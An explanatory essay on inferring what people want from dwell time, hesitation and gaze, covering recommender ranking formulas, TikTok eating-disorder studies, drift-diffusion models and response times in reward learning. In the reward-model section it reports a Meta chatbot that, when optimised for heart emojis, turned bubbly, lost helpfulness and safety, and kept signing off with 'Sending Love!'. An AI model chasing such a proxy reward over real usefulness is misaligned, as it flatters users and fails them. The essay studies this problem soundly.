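# Dwell time, hesitation and gaze as evidence of what people want

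## Inferring wants from behaviour: the basic ideas

Phones, websites and apps record much of what people do with them, including small acts that people rarely decide on, such as how long they stay on a post, how long they pause before choosing, where they rest the cursor and, if a camera is running, where they look. These acts are micro-behaviours. Companies read them as signs of what people want and use them to decide what to show next. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have asked how far that reading can be trusted.

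*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who sits down in front of a bowl of chips and eats nearly all of them before noticing. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl to another table. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, but a well-meaning host who assumes that the guest wants chips because he ate them can make things worse.

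Online platforms are in the host's position. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside the usual complaint that platforms serve advertisers and not users, and imagine a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare but which can observe only their behaviour. It still goes wrong for the same reason as the host, and it has far finer control over what it serves. A host can't engineer each chip so that the guest eats as many as possible, but a platform can come close by choosing from a vast amount of content.

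Kleinberg and colleagues borrow two labels to describe the guest's divided state. "System 1" is fast, impulsive control, which leads the guest to take the next chip because it is there. "System 2" is deliberate control, which the guest uses to decide in advance how many chips to eat, if any. Psychologists attach a good deal of theory to these terms, but Kleinberg and colleagues use them without it, and one can do so without believing that the brain contains two separate systems. They do count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, although they deny that every appeal to system 1 leaves a person worse off. Favouring system 2 is a reasonable starting point for chips, though people also make plans that are too strict.

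### Revealed preference

The host's inference has a long history in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. This definition usually comes with a consistency condition, under which someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y over X on another occasion when both are available.

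People break this condition for ordinary reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, Erna takes nothing. Offered an apple, an orange or nothing, Erna takes the apple. These choices seem to show that Erna prefers taking nothing to taking an apple, and also the reverse. Erna actually likes apples but dislikes taking the last piece of fruit. Anyone at the table could see this, but a list of Erna's choices would not show it.

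Most economists did not fully follow Samuelson and continued to treat preferences as something in the mind, for which choices are evidence. Here, "revealed preference" means the practical assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues find this assumption nearly everywhere in the way platforms model their users. If preference is just choice, then the guest in the chips example preferred the chips. The host can be mistaken about what the guest prefers only if that preference is something distinct from the eating.

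### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what people tell a system on purpose, through star ratings, surveys, thumbs up or down, or a "not interested" button. Implicit feedback is information about people's preferences drawn from their behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, songs played to the end and time spent on a page. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) lists some standard ways implicit feedback can mislead: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person may seem to ignore an item that never appeared on the screen.

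Systems rely on behaviour anyway because there is so much of it, while explicit feedback is rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1 to 3% of chatbot users rate answers. It cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appears to rely on a 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a software vendor, so the figure is rough at best. Counts from working systems are firmer and also show little explicit feedback. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched about 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant and found 65 presses of the dislike button, or 0.16%, compared with 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart emoji. The 1 to 3% figure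 is a share of users, while the *UXBench* and Meta figures are based on sessions and messages, so all three could be true.

Ratings have other problems besides scarcity. Wang and colleagues note that people who leave ratings often hold extreme opinions, and Chang and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Explicit feedback can also be as much a product of system 1 as a lingering glance. Hong and colleagues remark that people press the dislike button as an immediate reaction, without deliberating.

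Implicit feedback can be ambiguous. Someone who shares a chatbot's answer may admire it or may want to complain about it, so Hong and colleagues looked for behaviour with a clearer meaning. They examined the turns just before explicit dislikes and found that users had often skimmed, sending the next message within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the answer. They then searched for the same pattern where users had given no explicit rating. This sensible procedure uses scarce explicit feedback to interpret the more plentiful implicit kind. Results from training on implicit feedback are mixed so far. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that adding the content of users' implicit feedback improved a model on short, human-designed questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

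### Recommenders, reward models and value learning

A recommender is an algorithm that selects, filters and personalises content, such as the posts in a social feed or the next song on a streaming service. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with search, where the user types a query first. A recommender often has no query, so it relies on records of what people did before. Most recommenders also look for patterns across users ("people who liked this also liked that"), so one person's idle lingering on a post can affect what strangers see.

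A reward model is a model trained to predict how much people will like an output; its score then guides the training of another system. The heart emoji at Meta is a clear case. Han and colleagues collected a million examples of chatbot answers, some with hearts and most without, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a given answer would get one. Next they had a chatbot write several candidate answers to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and training pushed the chatbot towards the answers that scored well. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, pulled in their own directions. (Han and colleagues call the hearts implicit feedback. Since users add them on purpose, they are explicit in the sense used here.)

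In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its tone grew bubbly and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the training was pushed too far, the chatbot kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a warm note.

The reward model predicted hearts well, so poor prediction was not the cause. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. But hearts were only loosely tied to a good answer. Han and colleagues had checked this link beforehand and found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But coming back is also behaviour, and like the guest's return to the bowl, it may not show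 what a person wants.

Both kinds of system belong to a broader project, value learning, which covers methods by which a machine infers what people value from their behaviour, choices or statements. All of these methods have to get from something visible to something hidden. *UPSHIFT* (2026) has an unusually clear statement of the problem for chatbots. Let R stand for a user's satisfaction with an answer. It exists in the user's judgment, and no outside system can observe it. The system can observe the user stepping in with a correction or a complaint, and the method assumes that

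E[ R(next answer) − R(previous answer) | the user gave feedback in between ] > 0.

The inequality means that, on average, users are more satisfied with the answer after they step in than with the one before. This can fail in any single conversation if the chatbot misunderstands the correction or the user's goal changes halfway. The inequality is an assumption about people that a log of messages cannot confirm, because the log does not record R. Other methods of value learning also need some assumption of this type. Satisfaction with the next answer is also much narrower than values, which Stray and colleagues define as what a person or group considers important in life.

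### Four steps from behaviour to endorsement

Inferring what people want from their behaviour takes several steps. If a phone plays a three-minute video to the end at midnight, a system can conclude that its owner wants more videos like it only by inferring that the owner was paying attention, that the attention reflected a momentary pull, that the pull reflected a preference, and that the owner would endorse that preference. Each step can fail on its own. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three.

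Behaviour is imperfect evidence of attention. A video may play while the person who started it is doing something else. The same behaviour can also be stronger or weaker evidence depending on what is on the screen. Chang and colleagues recorded people's cursor movements and, through webcams, their gaze as they read chatbot answers. With long answers, the cursor followed the eyes closely because readers had to move it into the text box to scroll. With short answers, the two were only weakly related. A cursor resting on a paragraph is therefore decent evidence of reading when the answer is long, but poor evidence when it is short.

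A pull is an inclination, at that moment, to stay with a thing or to take it. People often attend to things without feeling any pull towards them. They reread a confusing sentence, search a form for the right box, or study an alarming headline to find out whether the danger is near them. Layout also affects where people look. When Chang and colleagues put two answers side by side, readers looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand answer and around the top middle of the left-hand one. A system that ignored this would attribute effects of the layout to the writing.

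**From pull to preference.** This is where the chips belong. A pull concerns one thing, while a preference compares at least two, and at midnight one of the alternatives was sleep. The log has no entry for sleep. Even among the options on the screen, a person can take one without preferring it, and researchers have several names for the ways this happens:

- An impulse leads to a premature, poorly planned act in pursuit of gratification, in the account of Kandeğer (2025), in *Overlapping Spectrum of Impulsivity and Compulsivity Across Psychiatric Disorders*.
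- A compulsion is a repeated act that people feel they have to perform while aware that it does not fit their overall goal, as Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019), in *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, put it.
- Addiction, in ASAM's *Definition of Addiction* (2021), from the American Society of Addiction Medicine, is a treatable, chronic disease in which substance use or other behaviour becomes compulsive and often continues despite harm.
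- A habit is a heavily practised behaviour that a cue sets off without the person having its goal in mind, according to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*.

The categories overlap. Kandeğer gives the example of a person who starts smoking for pleasure and ends up smoking at fixed times and places to avoid withdrawal. In a log, all four can look like keen interest. Someone who opens an app forty times a day might be enjoying it, relieving anxiety, or reaching for the phone out of habit whenever a lift door closes.

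**From preference to endorsement.** Suppose the owner of the phone was paying attention, felt drawn to the video and, with sleep in mind, still preferred to watch. That preference may still rest on a mistake. If the video was about a miracle diet, the viewer may have chosen it carefully and sincerely but would no longer want to watch it after learning that the diet does not work. In such cases, philosophers refer to the preferences a person would have after calm, informed and careful deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no easy way to work out those preferences from a person's present preferences and circumstances.

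More data helps with some of these failures but not others. Accidental clicks and abandoned phones are mostly noise, much of which averages out over millions of users. Layout effects do not average out, but a company can measure them by showing the same item in different positions. The chips are a harder case because the error always runs in the same direction. Watching a million guests empty the bowl would only strengthen the conclusion that people want chips. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a rise in engagement can accompany either a gain or a loss in welfare, and that a platform may not be able to tell which it has caused, even with detailed behavioural records and controlled experiments. To find out, it needs another kind of evidence, and they argue that even a small amount can help.

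## Dwell time: what lingering measures and how systems use it

Dwell time is how long a person stays on an item. News sites usually measure it from when a reader opens an article until the reader leaves it. In a feed, it is the time a post is on the screen, and for video it is usually called watch time or viewing time. The user doesn't have to do anything but be present, so a platform gets a figure for every item it shows, including the great majority that nobody likes, shares or comments on. Short video produces these figures fastest. The average TikTok video lasts about 30 seconds (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*), so an hour in the app yields more than a hundred measurements.

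### Dwell time in a ranking score

A social feed chooses its posts in stages. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, draws on the account in Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*. Moderation first removes posts that break the rules. A quick filter then cuts the rest to about 500 candidates for each user, and a ranking model gives every candidate a score. A last pass rearranges the list, for example to stop one account from filling the screen. Dwell time enters at the scoring stage, which Thorburn and colleagues represent with a simplified formula:

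Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this post. Expected dwell time is also a prediction, because the user hasn't seen the post yet. The platform bases it largely on how long similar people stayed on similar posts. The terms with minus signs estimate what kind of post it is, rather than how the user will respond to it. Real formulas are longer and their weights differ, but this general form is common. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes the core of most social platforms' ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement, and its author believes the same is true of YouTube, Netflix and Amazon.

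Suppose the next post could be a friend's holiday photos or a video of a motorway crash. The formula gives no unit for dwell time, so this example uses minutes. The probabilities below are invented.

| Term | Weight | Holiday photos | Crash video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
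| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Score** | | **0.82** | **1.33** |

The crash video ranks higher, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photos and the video loses 0.85 points in penalties. Without the dwell term, the photos would score 0.42 and the video −0.67. The unit matters as much as the weight. If the platform measured dwell time in seconds and kept the weight of 4, three and a half seconds of expected dwell time would add as much to the score as a guaranteed like, comment and share combined, and the feed would in effect rank by dwell time alone.

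### From clicks to minutes

Platforms turned to dwell time because clicks had proved unreliable. People click before they have seen the content, so a click measures the appeal of a headline or thumbnail. In 2014, Yahoo scientists analysed behaviour on the company's home page and argued that time spent was a better guide to what readers enjoyed, as MarTech's *Yahoo Scientists* reported at the time. When they changed the recommendation algorithm to maximise dwell time instead of clicks, dwell time rose, and so did clicks. The scientists thought that readers might have liked the recommendations better and come back to click more.

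YouTube had made a similar move in 2012, when it began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that they only opened. By 2016 its engineers were training a model to do this by weighting each click by the minutes watched and counting each appearance without a click as one. Suppose a video appears 100 times, and five people click and watch for four minutes each. The weighted clicks come to 20 and the non-clicks to 95, so a model trained to estimate the odds of a click will give about 0.21. The average time watched per appearance is 0.20 minutes. The two numbers stay close as long as clicks are rare, so the model's estimate of the odds can be used to predict watch time.

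Companies today mostly disclose lists of signals. For TikTok, whose design the European Commission has investigated as possibly addictive, Griffiths and colleagues list likes, comments, shares and follows, along with watch time, completion rates, replays, pauses, and the speed and direction of swipes. The weight of each signal remains a trade secret. The ranking code that X published in January 2026 has the same structure as the formula above. A model predicts the probability of various actions, including dwelling on the post, and the program adds up the weighted probabilities.

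It is harder to say how chat assistants use dwell time, because a long conversation is a poor sign of a good one. A person may get a bug fixed in two minutes or spend forty minutes making no progress. In August 2025 OpenAI said it judged ChatGPT by whether people left having done what they came for, not by time spent, though it also paid attention to whether they returned. Outsiders can't tell from this statement of aims which signals OpenAI uses to train its models.

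### What else moves the clock

The largest distortion is what engineers call duration bias. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after two minutes has produced four times as much watch time as someone who watched a 30-second video to the end. A system that ranks by raw watch time will favour long videos whether or not people like them, and creators will notice and make longer ones.

Using the fraction watched corrects for the advantage of long videos but favors short ones, since almost anyone will finish a five-second clip. A better method compares each view with other views of videos of about the same length. Watching 40 seconds of a one-minute video suggests interest if most people leave after 20 seconds, but watching 40 seconds of a ten-minute video suggests a lack of interest if most people stay for three minutes. This method still can't distinguish mildly amused viewers from delighted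 ones when a video is very short, because both watch to the end and neither can watch longer without replaying it.

In Yahoo's data, readers spent longer on longer articles, up to about 1,000 words, after which length hardly mattered. They spent less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and less on slideshows than on articles. A company can correct for these effects by comparing items of similar length and the same format, read on the same type of device. Topic is harder to correct for. Yahoo's readers spent the most time on politics and science and the least on food and entertainment. Perhaps they cared more about politics, or perhaps a piece on tax policy takes more effort to read than a recipe. Correcting for topic may erase a real preference, but without the correction the system will keep rewarding text for being difficult.

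Autoplay can start the clock without any choice by the viewer, and an idle screen keeps it running after the viewer has gone to make tea. A ceiling limits the damage. Liu (2026), in *From Explicit Elements to Implicit Intent*, proposes a score for how deeply a shopper is engaged with a shop's products:

score = 0.40 · (share of time on product pages) + 0.30 · min(1, average seconds per product page / 120) + 0.30 · min(1, page value / 50)

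Page value is a Google Analytics figure for how much a page contributes to sales. Time beyond two minutes per page adds nothing to the middle term, so an abandoned tab can score as high on it as a page someone reads attentively, but no higher. Liu chose the weights by hand, and the two-minute ceiling is also a design choice rather than a finding about shoppers.

These distortions come from the item or the device, but others come from the viewer. In Brown's example, a person scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at another, which makes more videos like the second likely to appear. The person may enjoy such videos and want more. Or the video may merely have caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two, think the second a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and want something else entirely. They may have watched in order to hate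 it, or they may not have been watching at all because their spouse started talking. The recorded dwell time is the same in all six cases. Brown adds that stopping at a flashy video barely counts as a decision, so it is odd to treat the pause as a truer sign of preference than a rating.

Interruptions by spouses will mostly average out over many users, as accidental clicks do. The effects of shock and worry will not. Nearly everyone stops to look at a crash, so shock affects most users in the same way. Worry is perhaps the hardest case, because a worried person may look longest at what makes the worry worse.

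### An anxiety chart that grew

A recent prototype shows how a designer's guess about lingering can become a rule. Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026) built a personal health dashboard that rearranges itself. Users can like or dislike each panel and drag panels about, and the software records how long the cursor rests on each one, ignoring anything under half a second. It includes the three panels with the most hovering in written instructions for a language model, GPT-5-mini, which designs the next layout. The instructions describe the user as "deeply investigating these metrics" and tell the model to enlarge them or turn them into detailed charts, and not to simplify them.

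One user, whom the paper calls Elena, is a 26-year-old athlete who reported low stress. Her cursor rested for a long time on three panels, including an anxiety heatmap, and all three were wide in the next layout. The paper reports that the panels Marcus, a 45-year-old with medium stress, hovered over most were also wide in his next layout. These were the anxiety heatmap and resting heart rate. The evidence for Marcus is weaker because one table in the paper records only a dislike, while another also records hovering. Priya, who reported high stress, hovered mostly over an hourly stress chart and the anxiety heatmap, and the system widened or kept both.

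The six users were real people who filled in a questionnaire and used the dashboard, but the health readings were synthetic, so the study can't show how people behave when they see their own anxiety on a chart. It also has no layouts from before the changes to compare with those after. It does show that a chart grows when a user hovers over it for long enough, as the rule specifies.

Santilli and colleagues assumed that people abandon confusing material rather than keep studying it, so a long hover must mean interest. Elsewhere they concede that it may equally mean confusion, hesitation, distraction or a need for more reading time. If the assumption is wrong, the system will keep adapting in the wrong direction until the user presses like or dislike. For example, a person who keeps checking an anxiety chart out of fear gets a bigger chart, which is harder to look away from, and the extra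 hovering then counts as further evidence of interest. Nobody in the study is known to have experienced this, but nothing in the design would prevent it.

### How strongly viewing time steers a feed

Outsiders can test a feed by creating accounts that behave in a fixed way and recording what they are shown, as The Wall Street Journal did with TikTok in 2021. Its automated accounts had assigned interests, which they expressed only by lingering on some videos and moving past others. Soon, 93% of the videos shown to one account with an interest in sadness were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a program with only one. That is fair, but the test showed that lingering alone can be enough to shape a feed.

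In 2022, Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, again using automated accounts, found that following an account changed a TikTok feed most, then liking, then how much of a video the account watched. A single like therefore appears to count for more than a single long view. But people rarely follow or like anything, while they watch something every few seconds, so the many weak signals from watching can easily shift a feed more than a few likes or follows.

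### The feeds of people with eating disorders

The most telling evidence comes from people with illnesses rather than from automated accounts. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared a month of TikTok use by 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia nervosa, with that of 49 healthy controls. The participants donated their own data, which covered 1.03 million videos. TikTok lets users download a file with a link to every video it has delivered to them, and researchers can follow the links to collect hashtags and match them with the user's likes.

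The researchers looked for four kinds of video: appearance-oriented, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders. For each kind they modelled two separate things, the likelihood that the algorithm would deliver such a video and the likelihood that the user would "like" it. The models were multi-level, meaning that they allowed for the fact that thousands of videos came from the same person. The newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the results for delivery:

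| Kind of video | Extra delivery to users with eating disorders | As a multiple of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | about 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | about 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | about 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | about 44 |

The last figure is very high, but it is presumably a multiple of a very small number, since healthy users have little reason to come across such videos. The dieting figure may matter more because dieting videos are common. Users whose feeds were more skewed towards these four kinds of video also had more severe symptoms.

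Likes differed much less. Griffiths and colleagues' 2026 review reports that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. They take this as a sign that passive signals such as watch time shape the feed. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if likes determined the feed, one would expect people with unusual feeds to have unusual patterns of liking too.

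The study doesn't prove that viewing time shaped the feeds, however. A small difference in likes could have compounded. If it raised the share of dieting videos in one group's feed by 10% a day relative to the other's, the gap would be seventeenfold after 30 days. Searches, follows, comments and activity from long before the month began could also have contributed. A study of donated data can't change viewing time while holding everything else fixed, as the automated accounts do, so it can't settle the question. In the review's abstract, the algorithm "may be more responsive" to passive signals, but the advice to clinicians takes that sensitivity as given and concludes that merely refraining from likes is unlikely to change what a patient sees.

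Interviews are consistent with this suspicion. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, young people with experience of eating disorders described watching a single video and then being unable to get away from similar ones, a theme the researchers named "View One, See More". Another theme was "Morbid Curiosity", a good name for attention without any wish for more. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews in which some people felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with eating-disorder material. Many of the same interviewees used the platforms for recovery advice and body-positive messages. None of the interviewees could see the algorithm, and people are often wrong about why a video reached them, but they do know whether they wanted it.

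Stray and colleagues also ask whether a platform should withhold dieting videos from people with eating disorders, even those who ask for them, if it can infer the disorder and research indicates that the videos harm such people. Dwell time doesn't help answer this, since someone who asks for the videos and someone who dreads them may both watch to the end.

### What the minutes predict

Yahoo's results and the Journal's automated accounts suggest that dwell time predicts attention well. Even the feeds in the eating-disorder study were accurate in one sense, because people with anorexia are preoccupied with food and bodies. There is less evidence over longer periods, and Yahoo's scientists left open whether optimizing for dwell time would make people visit on more days.

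A feed has trouble telling apart two things that hold the same person's attention for different reasons. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, examined a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders and counted the videos with hashtags about recovery and those with hashtags that promote the disorder. People who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that participants ranked in the same order on both counts, and it was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how much TikTok each person watched.

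Part of the overlap comes from the videos themselves. In a separate sample of 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained material that reinforced disordered eating, such as weight comparisons. But a person trying to recover also has reason to linger on both kinds of video, watching recovery content for help and disordered-eating content out of comparison or fear. A ranking model that learns from lingering will have little basis for telling them apart. Correlations can't show that this happened. The study also found no clear link in either direction between recovery videos and the severity of symptoms, though it was too small to detect a modest one.

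Total time can mislead in the same way. In the 2024 comparison, people with eating disorders found it substantially harder to disengage from TikTok than healthy controls did, although the platform's records showed no statistically significant difference in how long the two groups had used it.

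## Hesitation: what slow and fast choices reveal

Hesitation comes before people choose something, while dwell time starts once they have reached it. The usual measure of hesitation is response time, the time between seeing the options and picking one. A company can record it whenever its software offers a choice, such as between two films or two draft answers from a chatbot. Response time may show how strongly someone preferred the option they picked, which the choice alone doesn't show.

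### The drift-diffusion model

Most attempts to read preferences from response times use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have relied on since the 1970s to explain both what people choose and how long they take. Suppose someone is deciding between soup and salad. The model treats their thinking as a running tally of evidence that starts at 0. Thoughts in favour of soup push the tally up, and thoughts in favour of salad push it down. The tally moves erratically, but with a constant average rate m, called the drift, which equals the soup's value minus the salad's. The person orders soup if the tally reaches +1 first, and salad if it reaches −1 first.

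If the random part of the movement has a standard size, and soup is the better option, two formulas follow:

chance of choosing soup = 1 / (1 + exp(−2m))

mean time = tanh(m) / m

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Time is in abstract units, and the mean time is longest, at 1, when the two options are equally good.

If m = 1, the person orders soup 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. If m = 0.2, they order it only 60% of the time and take 0.99 units. So a weaker preference makes choices both slower and less consistent.

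An observer can also estimate m from the choices and their times, by counting each choice of soup as +1 and each choice of salad as −1, then dividing the average choice by the mean time. With m = 1, the average choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the mean time is 0.76, which gives 1. With m = 0.2, the average choice is about 0.2 and the mean time is 0.99, which gives about 0.2. This works because the tally climbs by m per unit of time on average, so its average end point is m times the mean time. That end point is also the average choice, since every tally ends at +1 for soup or −1 for salad.

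Response times help most when someone almost always makes the same choice. Someone with m = 3 picks the better option 99.8% of the time, and someone with m = 4 does so 99.97% of the time. A hundred choices would hardly distinguish them, but the second person's mean response time is a quarter shorter, 0.25 instead of 0.33.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Cautious people wait for more evidence, which the model represents by moving the boundaries further out. With boundaries at +2 and −2 and the same m = 1, the person takes 1.93 units on average and the division gives 0.5, so caution looks like lukewarmness. People also need time to see or read the options before they weigh them. If that adds half a unit to the m = 1 case, the estimate drops to 0.60. Finally, the tally has to start at 0, which means that the person leans neither way before thinking. (Another version of the model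 gives extra weight to whichever option the person is looking at.)

### Close calls are slow

In laboratory experiments, people take longer to decide when the options are closer together. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces the evidence from work on favourite colours in 1937, through experiments in the 1960s in which people judged which of two numbers was larger, to recent studies of gambles and of choices between money now and money later. Oddly, as earlier economists had noticed, this means that people spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them. A plausible explanation is that people take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference.

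Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors use the pattern to repair a weakness in revealed preference. People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, so economists treat each choice as the product of a stable preference plus noise. Choices alone then reveal nothing about the preference unless the economist assumes something about the noise. In one example, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the sure thing 60% of the time, but the gamble is worth slightly more to them on average, because when they do prefer it, they can prefer it by a lot. An economist who assumes symmetrical noise will wrongly conclude that they prefer the sure thing.

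Response times can expose such cases. Let p be the chance of choosing x over y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of the choices of x and of y that the person has made by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person prefers x, or is at least indifferent, if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_x(t) for every t.

To pass the test, x must have been chosen at least as often as y by every deadline, whether that is one second, two or ten. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, only that people choose faster when the difference in value at the moment of choice is larger. In the gamble example, the fastest choices would all be for the gamble, because only the gamble is ever far ahead in value, but the sure thing would later overtake it in number of choices. Neither option leads at every deadline, so the test is inconclusive, which is better than giving the wrong answer.

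If noise is symmetrical, response times can even show how someone ranks two options they have never compared. Someone who slowly picks tea over coffee but instantly picks tea over cocoa probably likes coffee more than cocoa. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that when choices are noisy, this inference should compare a particular percentile of the response times, not the averages. The percentile depends on how often the person picked tea. If they picked it over coffee 80% of the time, it is the 25th percentile.

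### Response times in reward learning

People who train reward models usually show an annotator two outputs and record which one the annotator prefers. Each answer carries little information, so it makes sense to also record how long the annotator took to choose.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to infer preferences from response times as well as choices. Its program chooses which pairs of options to ask a person about and tries to find that person's favourite within a fixed amount of their time. In the paper's example, customers of an online shop skip nearly everything, but a quick skip suggests firm dislike and a slow one suggests mild interest. The method divides average choice by average time for each pair, then fits a line relating the results to the options' features. On problems built from three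 sets of real choices and times, it picked the wrong favourite less often than methods that used choices alone. The gain came mainly from strong preferences. However, Li and colleagues simulated the answers in these tests from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant, so the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes.

That method also needs several answers to each question, which large training sets seldom have. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a way around this for reward models built from neural networks. They first make a rough guess r₀ at the preference for each pair and a prediction t₀ of the average time that people would take over it. They then look for the preference r that minimises the average of

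[ Y − (T − t₀) · r₀ − r · t₀ ]²

where Y is the choice, coded +1 or −1, and T is the actual time. The middle term is a correction. Without it, any error in the predicted time would pass straight into the estimated preference, and with it small errors nearly cancel. For simple reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while theirs grows far more slowly. They also tested the method on a collection of about 500,000 generated images, where it beats the choice-only method. But an existing scoring model stood in for the human judges there, and every response time in the experiments was simulated.

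Response times from real annotators are harder to interpret. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times instead of drift-diffusion formulas. It compares each annotator's answers with one another, so that a slow worker does not look like an indifferent one, and trains the reward model to give larger differences to the faster choices. With simulated times, the method matched a standard one while using 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' preferences between chatbot answers, the real response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, had lengthened the times. The method itself seems sound, since replacing speed with the level of agreement among four annotators raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage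 points.

Two papers from May 2026 use response times to account for differences between people. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider anonymous annotators who each answer once. In this setting, choices alone can misstate the average preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A with a strength of 1, and 40% prefer answer B with a strength of 2. The average preference leans towards B by 0.2, yet about 54% of choices go to A, because choices don't record that B's supporters care twice as much. Dividing the average choice by the average response time still gives a lean of about 0.11 towards A.

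Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by its speed, using a formula that recovers the true average if everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundaries. With boundaries at +1 and −1, for example, a choice made in 0.2 units of time counts about 26 times as much as one made in 1 unit.

Their test with real people used 13,793 choices that 98 participants made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They hid who had made which choice, estimated the average preference from a sample, and compared it with the average of the participants' individual estimates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, their method scored about 0.998, a small gain over the choice-only method's already good score of about 0.993 to 0.994. The individual estimates also came from choices alone, so the test shows agreement with what the participants usually chose but doesn't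 show whether they would stand by it.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) explores how a model could predict a new person's preferences from a handful of examples, without retraining. It proves that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can't always do this from choices alone, however many examples it gets, but can if it also gets averaged response times. In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 93% to 91% for familiar types of people.

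Sun and colleagues also used real choices and response times from 42 people, who chose between two foods at a time, knowing they would get one of the two at random. With 16 examples from each new group, accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. This is the most encouraging of these results for real response times. However, it comes from a quiet laboratory, and Sun and colleagues warn that response times may be hard to measure reliably elsewhere.

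### When a fast choice is an impulse

All these methods treat a fast choice as a sign of strong preference, but the party guest's hand also reaches the chips quickly. The model can represent this by starting the tally closer to one option. Suppose a shopper at the till values a chocolate bar and an apple equally, so that m = 0, but the sight of the chocolate starts the tally at 0.5 instead of 0. The tally is then 0.5 from the chocolate and 1.5 from the apple. The shopper takes the chocolate 75% of the time, and the mean decision time is 0.75. The average choice is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the formula gives a preference of 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67, which is fairly strong, although the true value is 0.

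The error can also reverse a real preference. If the shopper prefers the apple with a strength of 0.3, the same head start still leads them to take the chocolate 63% of the time, in a mean time of 0.81. The formula then gives a preference of 0.32 for the chocolate, and as with the chips, more data would not correct the error.

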